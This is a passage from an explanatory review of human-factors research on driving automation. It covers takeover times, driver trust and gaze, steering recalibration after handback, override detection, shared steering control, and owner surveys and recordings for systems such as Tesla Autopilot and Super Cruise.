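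Talking seems to slow drivers much less. In the experiment by Körber and colleagues, young and older participants took over from an automated car in light, medium or heavy traffic, with or without a phone conversation. Averaged across these groups, the conversation slowed takeovers by about 0.15 seconds. Heavy traffic slowed them by about 0.95 seconds compared with light traffic, probably because drivers had more to look at before they could choose a manoeuvre.

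Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of mentally demanding tasks on takeover time, but they did not analyse what drivers did after taking over, so their finding does not show that only a driver's hands and eyes matter. Drivers' thoughts can also wander without any task. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, a 2022 paper, notes that this happens unintentionally when driving is monotonous, as it often is for someone supervising automation.

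Louw (2016) split 75 people into five groups to compare ways of taking drivers' attention off the road during simulated Level 2 driving. One group had a clear view and no task, two had light or heavy fog on the screen, one had heavy fog and a visual task, and one had a clear view and a memory task. When the drivers had to attend to a developing hazard, the groups first looked in different places, but these differences disappeared within a second. The groups did not differ in how many people crashed. Those who crashed in the first critical event had moved their eyes erratically.

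The experiment had only about 15 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in crashes. Still, it shows that drivers can look back at the road very quickly and then fail to avoid a collision, so eye position alone is a poor sign that a driver is ready.

### Does trust draw the eyes away?

Hergeth and colleagues had found that more trusting drivers watch the road less. Cai and colleagues tested this with 34 people who rode in a simulated Level 3 car. Participants had no other task and had to stay focused on the driving. A tablet beside them showed the speed limit, upcoming events such as roadworks, and how well the car could perceive its surroundings. After the drive, they rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

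During automated driving, people with higher trust took longer to look at the central mirror for the first time. Trust also predicted how long and how often people looked at the tablet. Cai and colleagues conclude that trusting drivers shift their attention from monitoring to secondary tasks, but their data support this only weakly.

The tablet showed information about the drive, so looking at it could be a way of monitoring the car. The fitted curve for time spent looking at the tablet during automated driving is almost symmetrical around average trust, so the least trusting people, like the most trusting, looked at it more than those in the middle. Trust had no significant link with how much people looked at the road or the speedometer, although Cai and colleagues write in their discussion that trusting drivers neglected the speedometer. They report 78 tests of the effect of trust, of which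 eight were significant. About four would be significant by chance if trust had no effect.

The later glance at the mirror is consistent with Hergeth's finding, but it may be one of those chance results. A single rating at the end of the drive also can't show whether trust changed where people looked or what they saw changed their trust.

### Drivers who watched and still crashed

Even when drivers look at a hazard in time, automation can delay their response to it. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, drivers began avoiding hazards later, and with less time left before a collision, when the automation was on than when they drove manually. The researchers found only one difference in when drivers first looked at a hazard, and they suspect it arose by chance. Most of the delay therefore seems to have come after drivers saw the hazard and before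 they acted to avoid it.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) found a more extreme case of this on a Swedish test track. Its three experiments had 106 participants, and the main result comes from 76 of them. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed the same 76 drivers' reactions in detail.

The participants sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that seemed to drive itself but was controlled by a safety driver in the back seat. For 30 minutes the car followed another XC90 at up to 70 km/h without a problem. The vehicle ahead then suddenly changed lanes and revealed either an inflatable dummy of a stationary car or a garbage bag. The participants' car did not brake or warn them, so they had to steer or brake themselves.

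Sixteen participants received written instructions beforehand, and the other 60 received classroom training. The researchers explained that participants had to supervise the car continuously, that it could not handle some situations, such as objects in the lane, and that they could steer or brake at any time. Anyone who looked away for too long or too often got a reminder on the instrument panel, followed by stronger ones if they ignored it. Thirty participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel. If they let go, a message appeared after 5 seconds, and a sound was added after 10.

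The obstacle first came into view about 11 seconds ahead, as the car passed over a crest. The vehicle in front then hid it until that vehicle changed lanes, which left about 3 seconds, or 60 m. In the last 2 seconds, all but one of the 76 participants kept their eyes on the road.

Twenty-one of them (28 percent) hit the obstacle.

| Group | Crashed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on wheel required | 9 of 30 | 30% |
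| Hands on wheel not required | 12 of 46 | 26% |
| Stationary car | 8 of 30 | 27% |
| Garbage bag | 13 of 46 | 28% |
| High trust | 21 of 46 | 46% |
| Medium trust | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| Low trust | 0 of 26 | 0% |

Of the drivers who crashed, about a third never put their hands on the wheel, about half never began to steer, and none braked. All 30 people who encountered the stationary car had been through the classroom training, but eight of them hit it.

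When asked afterwards, 95 percent of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the automation to act. Drivers with high trust and those with low trust showed the first sign of surprise at almost the same time, typically about 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle. But drivers with low trust typically began steering 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and those with high trust only 1.1 seconds before. At 70 km/h, those times correspond to distances of 37 m and 21 m from the obstacle.

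Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay with a theory that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and reacts when the prediction is wrong. An obstacle grows in the driver's field of view as the car approaches. A driver who expects the car to brake has a reason to let the obstacle grow larger before acting. In a 2019 study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, drivers whose adaptive cruise control failed silently braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control, which never brakes for traffic. If this theory is right, an early warning should help by making drivers predict the obstacle's approach sooner.

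The classroom training and the half-hour drive gave participants conflicting information. In Lee and See's terms, they learned about the automation's process in the training and saw its performance, which had been perfect, during the drive. Many of the drivers who crashed seem to have given more weight to the drive.

Trust cannot be the whole explanation, because 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle. Attention earlier in the drive may also have mattered. An analysis by Tivesten and colleagues (2019) found that 70 percent of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the previous half-hour. They may have looked up in time to see the obstacle but been too detached from the driving to realise they had to act. Keeping drivers' eyes on the road is worthwhile, but drivers also need a correct mental model.

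The link between trust and crashing is also uncertain because participants rated their trust after the event, when they knew whether they had crashed. Someone who has just driven into a dummy car may report high trust to explain the crash. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link as an association, not proof that trust caused the crashes.

The result on hands is uncertain because the groups were small. The drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed slightly more often and did not steer significantly earlier, but by a rough calculation, the rule could have reduced the crash rate by 17 percentage points or increased it by 25. Holding the wheel may help with other failures. In a 2017 experiment by Llaneras and colleagues, a car drifted out of its lane without warning, and drivers intervened more successfully if the system had required them to hold the wheel after they ignored reminders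 to look ahead.

The drivers who crashed described expectations that do not fit well with the idea that they let the car hit the obstacle because they knew nobody would get hurt. A garbage bag may also look harmless, and in the experiment that used both obstacles, fewer people steered around the bag (25 of 30) than around the car (29 of 30). But drivers who steered away from the car often did so too late. The exact share of 28 percent probably doesn't carry over to real roads, but the experiment shows that drivers can fail to act even when they are trained, reminded and watching.

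Victor and colleagues conclude that carmakers' two options are to build automation that does not rely on the driver or to make it unmistakable that the system only assists and needs an active driver. Reminders to look at the road don't remove the reliance on the driver or make the driver's role unmistakable.

### Expected requests and fixed budgets

Most participants in takeover experiments can guess that the car will hand over control, and many have already practised taking over. In 92 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the same people went through several conditions. Since people took over about one second faster on their second takeover, these studies probably underestimate how long an unprepared driver needs. At 120 km/h, a car travels 33 m in that second. A driver who has had no takeover request for months may be slower than any of these participants.

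Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, so it is unclear how the results would differ on the road. Liang and colleagues cite records from four vehicle manufacturers in which 1,143 takeovers took an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in Zhang's mostly simulated data. Real danger may make people faster, but manufacturers' test drivers are trained and paid to watch the road, so their times are weak evidence of how quickly a commuter reading email would take over.

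Experimenters can also choose any time budget, but a real car's depends on how early it detects the problem. To give 7 seconds' notice of a stationary obstacle at 130 km/h, a car must detect it from about 250 m away; 10 seconds' notice requires about 360 m. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest improving the range of sensors, or letting cars warn each other, rather than speeding up drivers.

They also warn against using their averages to set a safe time budget or to estimate how many drivers would crash. Crashes come from the slowest responses, such as those of drivers who have fallen asleep, and the experiments contain very few of those.

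## Experiments on steering and pedal control at takeover

A driver who takes over in good time, with eyes on the road, still has to turn the steering wheel by the right amount. That amount depends on the car's speed, which may have changed a lot since the driver last steered.

### What one degree of steering does

When the front wheels turn by a small angle δ, the car follows a circle. The radius of the circle is the wheelbase *L* (the distance between the front and rear axles) divided by δ in radians. A car going round a circle of radius *R* at speed *v* accelerates sideways at *v*²/*R*, so its sideways acceleration *a* is

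*a* = *v*²δ / *L*

In a car with a 2.8 m wheelbase, turning the road wheels by 1° (0.0175 radians) puts the car on a circle with a radius of about 160 m at any speed, but the sideways acceleration rises with the square of the speed.

| Speed | Sideways acceleration | Sideways movement in the first second |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 1.4 m/s² | 0.7 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 5.6 m/s² | 2.8 m |

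In a car with a steering ratio of 15:1, the driver turns the steering wheel 15° to turn the road wheels 1°. At 15 m/s, this movement shifts the car 0.7 m sideways in a second. If a driver who last steered at that speed takes over at 30 m/s and makes the same movement, the car shifts most of a lane in a second.

Most cars are less sensitive than this formula implies. At speed, the front tyres slip sideways a little and the car turns less sharply than its wheels point, which is called understeer. *Driver Adaptation to Changes in Automobile Handling Properties* (Russell, 2015) allows for this in its formula for the car's rate of turn by replacing *L* with *L* + *Kv*², where *K* measures how strongly the car understeers. With a plausible *K* of 0.003 s²/m, one degree produces 1.1 m/s² at 15 m/s and 2.9 m/s² at 30 m/s. The same hand movement then has about two and a half times the effect at the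 higher speed, rather than four times. Some cars also have active steering, which turns the road wheels less for a given hand movement as speed rises.

Braking uses the same grip as steering. Suppose the tyres can provide 8.5 m/s² in total on a dry road. Cornering and braking combine like the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, so a car cornering at 5.6 m/s² has about 6.4 m/s² left for braking. If the road is wet and the tyres can provide only 5 m/s², that much steering makes the car slide even without braking. Hard braking also takes weight off the rear wheels, so the back of the car is more likely to swing out. Electronic stability control cannot add grip, but it can counter a slide by braking individual wheels.

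### Steering a car that has changed

Drivers know that a car responds more sharply at high speed. In *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, Russell, Harbott and colleagues (2016) tested whether people can adjust their steering straight away when the car's response has changed since they last steered.

In a study that Kubota (2016) reported on for Stanford University, 22 people drove a real car on a test course. The car has no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, so the researchers could alter the steering with software. Russell's dissertation describes one group of 10 drivers whose steering ratio changed and another of 12 whose steering became heavier.

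On each run the car accelerated to 8 m/s (29 km/h) and held that speed while the participant steered between rows of cones. A light then showed whether to change lanes left or right. After the lane change the car steered itself back to the start, with the participant controlling only the speed. Each person did four runs with normal steering, ten with altered steering and six more with normal steering.

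For the first group, the steering ratio changed from 15:1 to 2:1. Turning the road wheels by 6° had taken 90° at the steering wheel, and now it took 12°. In a car without understeer, speeding up from about 9 mph to 67 mph (14 to 108 km/h) would increase the rate of turn for a given hand movement by the same factor. For the second group, the steering wheel became roughly twice as hard to turn, as if the power steering had failed. The researchers warned all the drivers about the change and let them try the new steering on the straight before the lane change.

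On the first run with the 2:1 ratio, drivers reversed steering direction far more often than before. They also reached their peak steering angle earlier, and the car rotated much less smoothly. Harbott explains in Popular Science's *New study* that drivers tended to overshoot the first big manoeuvre and then had to correct.

By the tenth run, none of the four measures differed significantly from normal driving, although two had not quite returned to their earlier averages. The ten runs included a little over two minutes of steering, spread over about half an hour. When the normal ratio came back, drivers at first reached their peak steering angle significantly later than at the beginning, but this difference was gone by the last run. Kubota reports that they initially turned the wheel too little for the lane change. This after-effect is good evidence that the drivers had learned a new relationship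 between hand movement and car movement, rather than just being startled by the change.

The heavier steering had hardly any effect. Drivers turned the wheel as fast as before and at the same moments. The only significant change was that the car rotated about 10 percent more jerkily, compared with about 400 percent more with the 2:1 ratio. Russell concludes that drivers steer by the angle of the wheel rather than by the force it takes to turn it, and probably cope with a heavier wheel by stiffening their arms. The heavier wheel resisted evenly, so the result may not apply to one that pulls to one side or suddenly goes slack when the car stops steering.

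Drivers who were warned about the new ratio still needed a period of adjustment. Co-author Ilana Nisky, quoted by Kubota, distinguishes explicit knowledge of a change from the implicit control of movement, which improves only with experience. In another experiment in the dissertation, the researchers told 11 drivers that the steering would work in reverse, so that turning the wheel left would send the car right. Two still veered off the course on the first reversed run, and another two hit cones at some point, though some drivers had hardly any visible trouble.

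### How far the track results carry over to the road

None of the drivers whose steering ratio changed missed a turn, but they were driving at only 8 m/s on a dry surface, which gave them room to wobble and recover. The same wobble at motorway speed could take a car out of its lane, though the study did not test that.

A more serious problem is that drivers are less familiar with a change in steering ratio than with a change in speed. They speed up and slow down every day, and many have years of practice in steering gently on motorways, but few have ever driven a car with a 2:1 ratio. Russell and colleagues may therefore have measured how long people take to learn an unfamiliar car, whereas a driver taking over on a motorway may only have to recall a familiar skill. The steering also changed abruptly and more than sevenfold. No comparison group steered continuously through the change, so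 the study can't show how much of the difficulty came from the automated part of the trip.

In a fourth experiment, Russell used software to make the car behave as if it were on ice. The change barely affected drivers who steered with small, smooth movements, because they stayed within the simulated tyres' grip, but those who steered more aggressively had to adapt. A driver who takes over gently may therefore avoid much of the problem, if the situation allows it.

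### Does watching the road help?

Drivers on the Stanford course could not see that the steering ratio had changed, but on a real trip they can see the road moving past faster and might adjust to it before taking the wheel. Mole, Markkula and colleagues (2019), in *Drivers Fail To Calibrate To Optic Flow Speed Changes During Automated Driving*, looked for this adjustment in 20 people at the University of Leeds.

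The simulated car drove round a bend at a constant 30 mph (48 km/h) for 10 to 12 seconds, drifting towards the outside of its lane. A tone signalled that participants should put their hands on the wheel. Two seconds later, they took control at a second tone and had 10 seconds to steer back to the centre. In some trials, the researchers moved the texture of the ground so that the car seemed to go 50 percent faster or slower, although its real speed and the position of the road stayed the same.

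When the false speed was present while people were steering, they kept closer to the inside of the bend if the car seemed fast than if it seemed slow, by roughly 10 cm on average. But when the false speed was present only during the automated part, it had no reliable effect on how they steered afterwards.

Mole and colleagues think the drivers probably never adjusted to the false speed while the car was steering. If so, someone who gives up control at 30 mph and gets it back at 45 mph starts with movements suited to 30 mph, which by the simple formula are 2.25 times too strong. The researchers also considered whether drivers had adjusted during automation and then readjusted within milliseconds of taking over, but thought this unlikely because steering errors in such experiments take a few seconds to develop.

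Another explanation is that drivers may steer by how fast the ground seems to be moving at that moment, without storing any adjustment to carry over from one period to the next. The automated period would then have no effect even on drivers who were fully ready to steer at a new speed. The real speed never changed in this experiment, so no participant had to take over a car that was going faster than before. The result is consistent with the idea that people need to steer to adjust, but it is weaker evidence for that idea than the paper's title suggests.

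In *Getting back into the loop*, Mole, Lappi and colleagues (2019) describe steering as a fast loop in which drivers see the road, move the wheel, see the result and move again. For the loop to work, drivers must scale their movements to the car and the conditions, which the researchers call calibration. They must also coordinate their gaze with their steering, normally by looking at the place they will reach in 1 to 2 seconds. At 30 m/s, that is 30 to 60 m ahead.

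Automation can disrupt both. In one of their examples, a driver hands over control at low speed on a dry road and reads email on the motorway. Rain begins, the car reaches roadworks and the driver has to take over. The driver knows the road is wet and can decide to slow down, but has had no practice steering at this speed on this surface. They have also been looking at a screen, so they may not yet have the view of the road ahead that they need to steer smoothly. If the framework is right, it helps to explain why a quick response can still lead to a poor takeover.

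### How long steering takes to settle

In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) measured how long drivers in a motorway simulator took to steer steadily after a Level 3 car returned control. On one drive, the automation switched off after a fixed six minutes. On another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. In both cases, drivers steered manually for a minute before the automation came back on.

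Drivers made few steering corrections in the first 10 seconds. Corrections then rose sharply and levelled off after about 35 to 40 seconds. Merat and colleagues interpret the small number of early corrections as a delay before drivers really resumed control. But the automation had been keeping the car in its lane on a gently curving road, so drivers may have had little to correct until the car began to drift. This part of the analysis also included only about two dozen people.

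Drivers looked at the road more steadily when the automation switched off after a fixed interval than when it switched off because they had looked away. Merat and colleagues conclude that people regain control better when they expect the change. The comparison can't separate the effect of expectation from that of inattention, because the second system was designed to return control to people who were not looking at the road.

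A later simulator study found much shorter times. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) combined 704 takeovers by 58 people, who played a puzzle game on a phone while the car drove through a town. Variation in steering wheel angle settled about 8 seconds after the takeover, and speed after 8 to 10 seconds. Heart rate took more than 10 seconds to settle, and the skin's electrical response, a sign of arousal, was still changing when the measurements ended.

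The researchers counted a measure as settled once it no longer differed significantly from its value in any later period. Their last period began 12 seconds after the takeover, so they could not have detected steering that took 35 seconds to settle. The driving also differed, as drivers in the town took over to deal with crossings, a lane change, a school area and parking. Some of the early steering may therefore have come from the manoeuvre itself.

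*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites other studies in which the time drivers took to regain stable control varied widely with the measure used. Kim et al. asked drivers to say "stable" when they felt fully in control, and got averages of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds in three experiments. Zhang et al. found that about a quarter of drivers were out of their lane for more than 10 seconds per minute, and that this continued for over five minutes. Most of these times are longer than the 5 to 7 seconds that experimenters often allow for the whole takeover.

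The 2024 study suggests that the time budget should cover both the driver's reaction and the settling that follows. An average reaction of 2.7 seconds plus 8 seconds of settling would take nearly 11 seconds. If people adjust only while they steer, extra time may not help a driver who spends it looking around with hands in lap. Returning control on a straight stretch well before the roadworks would help more, because the driver could get used to the steering before having to change lanes.

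### How software detects an override

The car's software also has to determine whether a movement of the wheel or a pedal means that the driver wants control. A common design measures how hard the driver twists the steering wheel or how far a pedal has moved, and treats anything above a threshold as an override. The thresholds that researchers use to time takeovers, such as 2° of steering, would be too low for this, because drivers often move the wheel that much just to stay in lane.

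If the automation switched off at an invented threshold of 2 newton metres of twisting force, the driver would have to push the rim of an ordinary steering wheel with about 11 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. A sleeping driver's arm could press that hard if it slumped onto one side of the wheel, and so could a driver's hands for a moment if a pothole jolted the wheel against them. In either case the car would stop steering although nobody had decided to take over.

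Such accidents would be rarer at a threshold of 8 newton metres, but a driver who swerved to avoid debris would have to push against the steering motor with about 42 newtons of force. When the motor stopped resisting, the driver would still be pushing hard and could easily turn the wheel too far. Turning the steering wheel an extra 15° turns the road wheels by one more degree, which at 30 m/s can add as much as 5.6 m/s² of sideways acceleration.

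Software can ignore brief jolts by responding only to force that lasts, for example, 0.3 seconds. This filters out a pothole but not a slumped arm, and at 30 m/s the car travels another 9 m before it responds to a deliberate swerve. A designer can also make the motor's resistance fade as the driver pushes harder, so that it never drops suddenly.

Steering and pressing a pedal often affect the automation differently. A driver who turns the wheel firmly usually wants a different path from the one the car has chosen. If the automation kept steering back to its own path, it would work against the driver, so the simplest solution is to switch off the automatic steering. Speed is easier to adjust without changing the path. A driver who presses the accelerator to get past a lorry may want to go faster for a few seconds and still have the car keep its lane. The accelerator can then override only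 the speed control, which resumes when the driver lifts their foot. Pressing the brake often switches the automation off, as it does with ordinary cruise control.

These rules vary between cars, which makes it hard for drivers to form a correct mental model. Ford's BlueCruise, for instance, stays on when the driver steers within the lane. A driver used to this could switch to a car in which a firm turn of the wheel cancels the automation, swerve around a pothole, then let go of the wheel and expect the car to keep steering. A partial override can also be dangerous if it is accidental. If an unconscious driver's foot rests on the accelerator, a car that gives the pedal priority could stay in its lane while continuing to speed up.

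### Pedals, button or steering wheel

In *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles*, Karimi, Barbin and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of switching off the automation in a simulator. Thirty drivers used the pedals, a button and the steering wheel on separate drives at up to 110 km/h. The car issued a takeover request 5 seconds before they had to start joining or leaving a motorway. On the last drive, they also came upon two crashed vehicles on a bend, visible from only 150 m away.

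Drivers generally took over fastest and most safely with the pedals, especially near the crashed vehicles. Those who had to press the button came closest to a collision. Taking over with the steering wheel was slow when drivers joined or left the motorway, and it produced the highest accelerations there. Karimi and colleagues suggest that steering may take more mental effort.

Only ten people used each control in the emergency. All the drivers had practised with the control they were about to use, but in a real car they would probably use whichever came to mind. According to Karimi and colleagues, Louw and colleagues (2015) found that drivers in heavy fog mostly braked, while those in light fog with no emergency most often turned the wheel. In a 2017 experiment by Petermeijer and colleagues, drivers who braked to take over needed longer to change lanes and turned the wheel further than those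 who took over by steering, so starting with the brake is not always better.

### Sharing the steering

Under any of these arrangements, the car can suddenly stop steering. If this happens at 30 m/s on a bend with a radius of 500 m while the driver is holding the wheel straight, the car drifts 0.9 m towards the outside of the bend in the first second. Shared control avoids the sudden change by letting the driver and the automation steer together for a few seconds while the driver's share grows.

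A simple way to do this is to mix two steering angles, the driver's and the automation's. In the following example, the automation uses the controller that steered Russell's car back to the start of the course. That car did not share the steering, so the mixing and the numbers in the situation are invented.

1. *Measure the error.* The car is 0.2 m to the left of its intended path and points 1° too far left.
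2. *Look ahead.* The controller works out how far off the path the car would be 5 m further on, which is 0.2 + 5 × 0.0175, or about 0.29 m.
3. *Calculate a correction.* It turns the road wheels by 0.052 radians (3°) for each metre of that error, so it steers about 0.9° to the right. On a bend, it adds the angle that the bend requires.
4. *Read the driver's input.* The driver has noticed the drift and turns the steering wheel far enough for 2° to the right, which is too much.
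5. *Mix the two.* If the driver's share is *s*, the road wheels turn by *s* × 2° + (1 − *s*) × 0.9°.
6. *Change the shares.* The software raises *s* as long as the driver's steering stays close to its own, and pauses if the two move apart.

| Driver's share | Angle of the road wheels | Excess over the automation's correction |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2° | 0.3° |
| 50% | 1.4° | 0.6° |
| 75% | 1.7° | 0.8° |
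| 100% | 2.0° | 1.1° |

At first the automation suppresses most of the driver's error. If the driver notices the car turning too sharply and eases off, the rest of the transfer goes smoothly. Otherwise, the full error still occurs later.

Mixing angles also has the drawback that the car becomes four times as sensitive to the driver's hands during the transfer. At a 25 percent share, the driver has to turn the steering wheel 60° to add one degree at the road wheels, but at full control only 15°. Russell and colleagues found at Stanford that drivers need time to learn a change in this ratio. Another design keeps the ratio fixed and has a motor push on the driver's steering wheel with less and less force. Drivers on the Stanford course coped well with a change in steering force, which favours this design, although nobody there tested a motor that was also steering the car.

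How drivers steer during a handback seems to depend on who starts the transfer. Maggi (2022) ran two simulator experiments on non-urgent handbacks with different amounts of steering assistance. Drivers were generally more engaged with the steering when they had started the transfer. Other research on handbacks found that the automation should keep a larger share of the steering when it starts the transfer, and that reducing the driver's share harmed both performance and comfort when the driver had started it. A driver who decides to take over probably already has a manoeuvre in mind, and assistance towards a different path interferes with it.

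Reducing the driver's steering input is most dangerous when the driver is taking over because the automation has made a mistake. If the software has missed a stopped vehicle, its share of the steering still directs the car towards it. A driver with a 25 percent share who steers 2° to get past would get only 0.5°. Shared control is therefore better suited to planned handbacks than to emergencies, unless a firm input gives the driver full control at once. That exception needs an override threshold, which is difficult to set.

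The main objection to shared control is that it blurs who is driving. When the driver has a 50 percent share of the steering and the car holds its lane, the driver can't easily tell whether their own steering is good or the automation is correcting it. They may relax their grip just as their share is growing. The SAE levels also assign each part of the driving to the person or the system, so they don't make it clear who was steering if the car crashes halfway through the transfer. A display could show the driver's share, but the driver would have to look away from the road to read it.

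## Surveys of owners and recordings of their driving

Most experiments on automated driving last a few hours, and the participants know that a researcher has arranged something for them to react to. Owners use their cars for years, with nobody beside them to step in. Much of the research on this everyday use comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit that American insurers fund.

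### What a name suggests

Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, reported a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers. Interviewers asked each person about two of five names for Level 2 systems, without describing the systems or mentioning the carmakers. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. For each of the other names, the figure was no higher than 33 percent, according to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019). Six percent thought it would be safe to nap with Autopilot, compared with 3 percent for the other names.

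About 800 people judged each name, so a gap of 15 percentage points is too large to be due to chance. But many of them probably knew that Autopilot was Tesla's and may have been thinking of what they had heard about the cars, so the survey can't separate the effect of the name from that of the cars' reputation.

A name can also lead people to underestimate what a system can do. General Motors designed Super Cruise, one of the other four, for hands-free driving, yet at least two-thirds of the people who heard that name did not say that it would be safe to let go of the wheel.

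Drivers don't always correct a wrong first impression by looking at the dashboard. In a second study that IIHS described in 2019, 80 volunteers watched videos of the display in a Mercedes E-Class. Most struggled to understand what was happening when the cruise control had not detected a vehicle ahead because it was still out of range. A short briefing on the icons did not solve this, but it helped people notice when the car had stopped steering. Many still could not explain why.

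IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey in which owners tended to think that their system kept helping to steer during a manual manoeuvre, even if it didn't. The General Motors system resumes steering only after the driver has returned to the centre of the lane and stopped steering, sometimes with a delay, so an owner who lets go of the wheel too soon may leave the car unsteered.

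### What owners say they do

*Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 604 Americans who regularly used Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist or Tesla's Autopilot. Only Super Cruise allowed hands-free driving. The first row of the table shows the share of respondents who were comfortable not watching the road while the car drove.

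| | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable not watching the road | 53% | 42% | 12% |
| Text at least sometimes, system on / off | 49% / 14% | 44% / 18% | 19% / 10% |
| Look away for more than a few seconds at least sometimes, on / off | 54% / 12% | 44% / 19% | 22% / 10% |
| Think looking away for that long is safe, on / off | 76% / 9% | 36% / 4% | 27% / 5% |
| Have had to intervene suddenly | 25% | 48% | 23% |

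Among Super Cruise users, 56 percent said they could text better with the system on, as did 46 percent of Autopilot users.

Owners who were comfortable not watching the road distinguished between situations. Of those with Super Cruise, 95 percent said they were comfortable doing this in free-flowing motorway traffic, and only 5 percent in bad weather. In Lee and See's terms, their trust has some resolution. But a missed obstacle is most dangerous on a fast motorway, where Ford's cruise control was designed not to slow for stationary vehicles.

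Across brands, the owners who had intervened most often were not the least comfortable, as we would expect if owners learned mainly from failures. Cadillac and Nissan owners reported sudden interventions about equally often, but the Cadillac owners were more than four times as likely to be comfortable not watching. Tesla owners had intervened most and were still far more comfortable than Nissan owners. The hands-free design of Super Cruise may explain part of the difference, but Mueller and colleagues could not separate the effect of a system from the kind of person who buys it. For example, about 60 percent of the Cadillac owners were 55 or older, compared with about 30 percent of the Tesla owners.

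How people responded may also have affected the results. Ninety percent of the Cadillac owners answered by telephone, while two-thirds of the Tesla owners answered online, where people may be franker or more careless. Ten percent of Tesla owners said they slept at least sometimes while driving with Autopilot on, and 6 percent said they did so with it off. Anyone who regularly slept at the wheel of an ordinary car would soon crash, so some of these people must have misread the question or answered carelessly. Half of the Tesla group also said they drove a Model X, although Tesla was selling far more of its cheaper models by then. Differences of a few percentage points therefore mean little, but careless answers can't easily explain a gap as wide as 53 to 12 percent.

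### Owners who leave the system off

The survey is less informative about undertrust because Mueller and colleagues wanted regular users and turned away 256 people who never or almost never used their system. These people made up about 28 percent of the roughly 920 contacted who seemed to own a system. The researchers did not report why these owners left it off.

Recordings show the same reluctance. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, lent a Volvo S90 to 29 people around Boston for four weeks each. The car had adaptive cruise control and a Level 2 system called Pilot Assist, which required hands on the wheel. On motorways and similar roads, the drivers drove without either system more than three-fifths of the time. They used Pilot Assist for 28 percent of their driving time in the first two weeks, but only 16 percent in the last two.

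The cameras could not record the reason. Some drivers may have come to distrust the steering, and others may have lost interest once it was no longer new. Before a software update in 2017, the steering often disengaged in curves or beside exits without lane markings. After the update it stayed on more continuously, but the next ten drivers did not use the automation significantly more than the ten before them. The last nine used it more, but the researchers had chosen them because they drove a lot on motorways, where the automation works best.

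Annoyance with safeguards is another possible reason, but most people seem to accept them. In Mueller's survey, about a fifth of the users who had received attention reminders called them at least somewhat annoying, while more than half of all users called them extremely helpful. IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (2022) reports that drivers in a national survey of more than 1,000 preferred automation with appropriate safeguards.

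Leaving a system off isn't always a sign of undertrust. Someone who drives mostly in town and knows that the system works best on motorways is right to leave it off there.

### Cars as a substitute for good eyesight

Some owners rely on automation because they no longer trust their own driving. Carolyn McBride, a 72-year-old Tesla owner who struggles to see at night, said her car had kept her from hitting a pedestrian (*New York Times*, September 2026, as reported by Carscoops). NPR's *Seniors embrace Tesla automated driving technology despite questions about safety* (2026) describes Joan Spalding, 89, who had a serious crash while turning left two years earlier. She now barely touches the wheel or pedals on the mountain roads near Denver, and considers the car's driving safer than her own.

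Tesla promotes the use of Full Self-Driving by older and disabled drivers. Its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Helps a Customer Maintain Independence* (2026) presents a 93-year-old woman who can now visit her son 400 miles (640 km) away. A footnote adds that the driver must stay attentive and ready to take over. According to Carscoops, the company reposted a testimonial from a man with cerebral palsy and called its system "a guardian angel". Landymore (2026), in *Elderly People Who Can't Drive Safely Anymore Are Buying Teslas*, reports that Tesla endorsed a video in which a 71-year-old buyer says, "My eyes are getting bad." Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the product's name after California's motor vehicle department sued it over misleading advertising.

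According to Lee and See, people base their trust in a machine partly on its purpose. These advertisements suggest that the car's purpose is to drive for people who can't drive well, but the footnote requires a driver who can take over when the car fails.

Spalding may be right that the car usually drives better than she does, but a Level 2 car and its driver have to be safe together. Suppose that an older driver without automation would crash once every 50,000 miles, and that the car makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles. A driver who catches 90 percent of the mistakes would crash once every 100,000 miles, half as often as without automation. A driver who catches 50 percent would crash once every 20,000 miles. With these invented numbers, the car helps only a driver who catches more than 80 percent of its mistakes. A driver with poor night vision may not see what the car has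 missed.

Guy Mangiamele of AMCI Testing, a firm that evaluates cars, told the *Times* that the Tesla system will get something wrong at some point, perhaps after 500 or 1,000 miles. If errors came at random, once every 1,000 miles on average, an 800-mile round trip would have a 55 percent chance of at least one, though many errors would be harmless.

Nobody knows how common such owners are. Tesla had more than 1.7 million active subscriptions in late 2026 but does not report subscribers' ages. The known cases come from journalists and from Tesla, which has no reason to publicize crashes involving these owners.

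### Eyes on the screen

MIT researchers recorded owners of the Tesla Model S and Model X over nearly 500,000 miles, according to Electrek. One analysis of these recordings, *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, covers 290 occasions on which drivers switched off Autopilot on the motorway without any emergency. ScienceAlert reports that with Autopilot on, most glances away from the road went to the large central screen, and 22 percent of them lasted more than two seconds, compared with 4 percent with Autopilot off.

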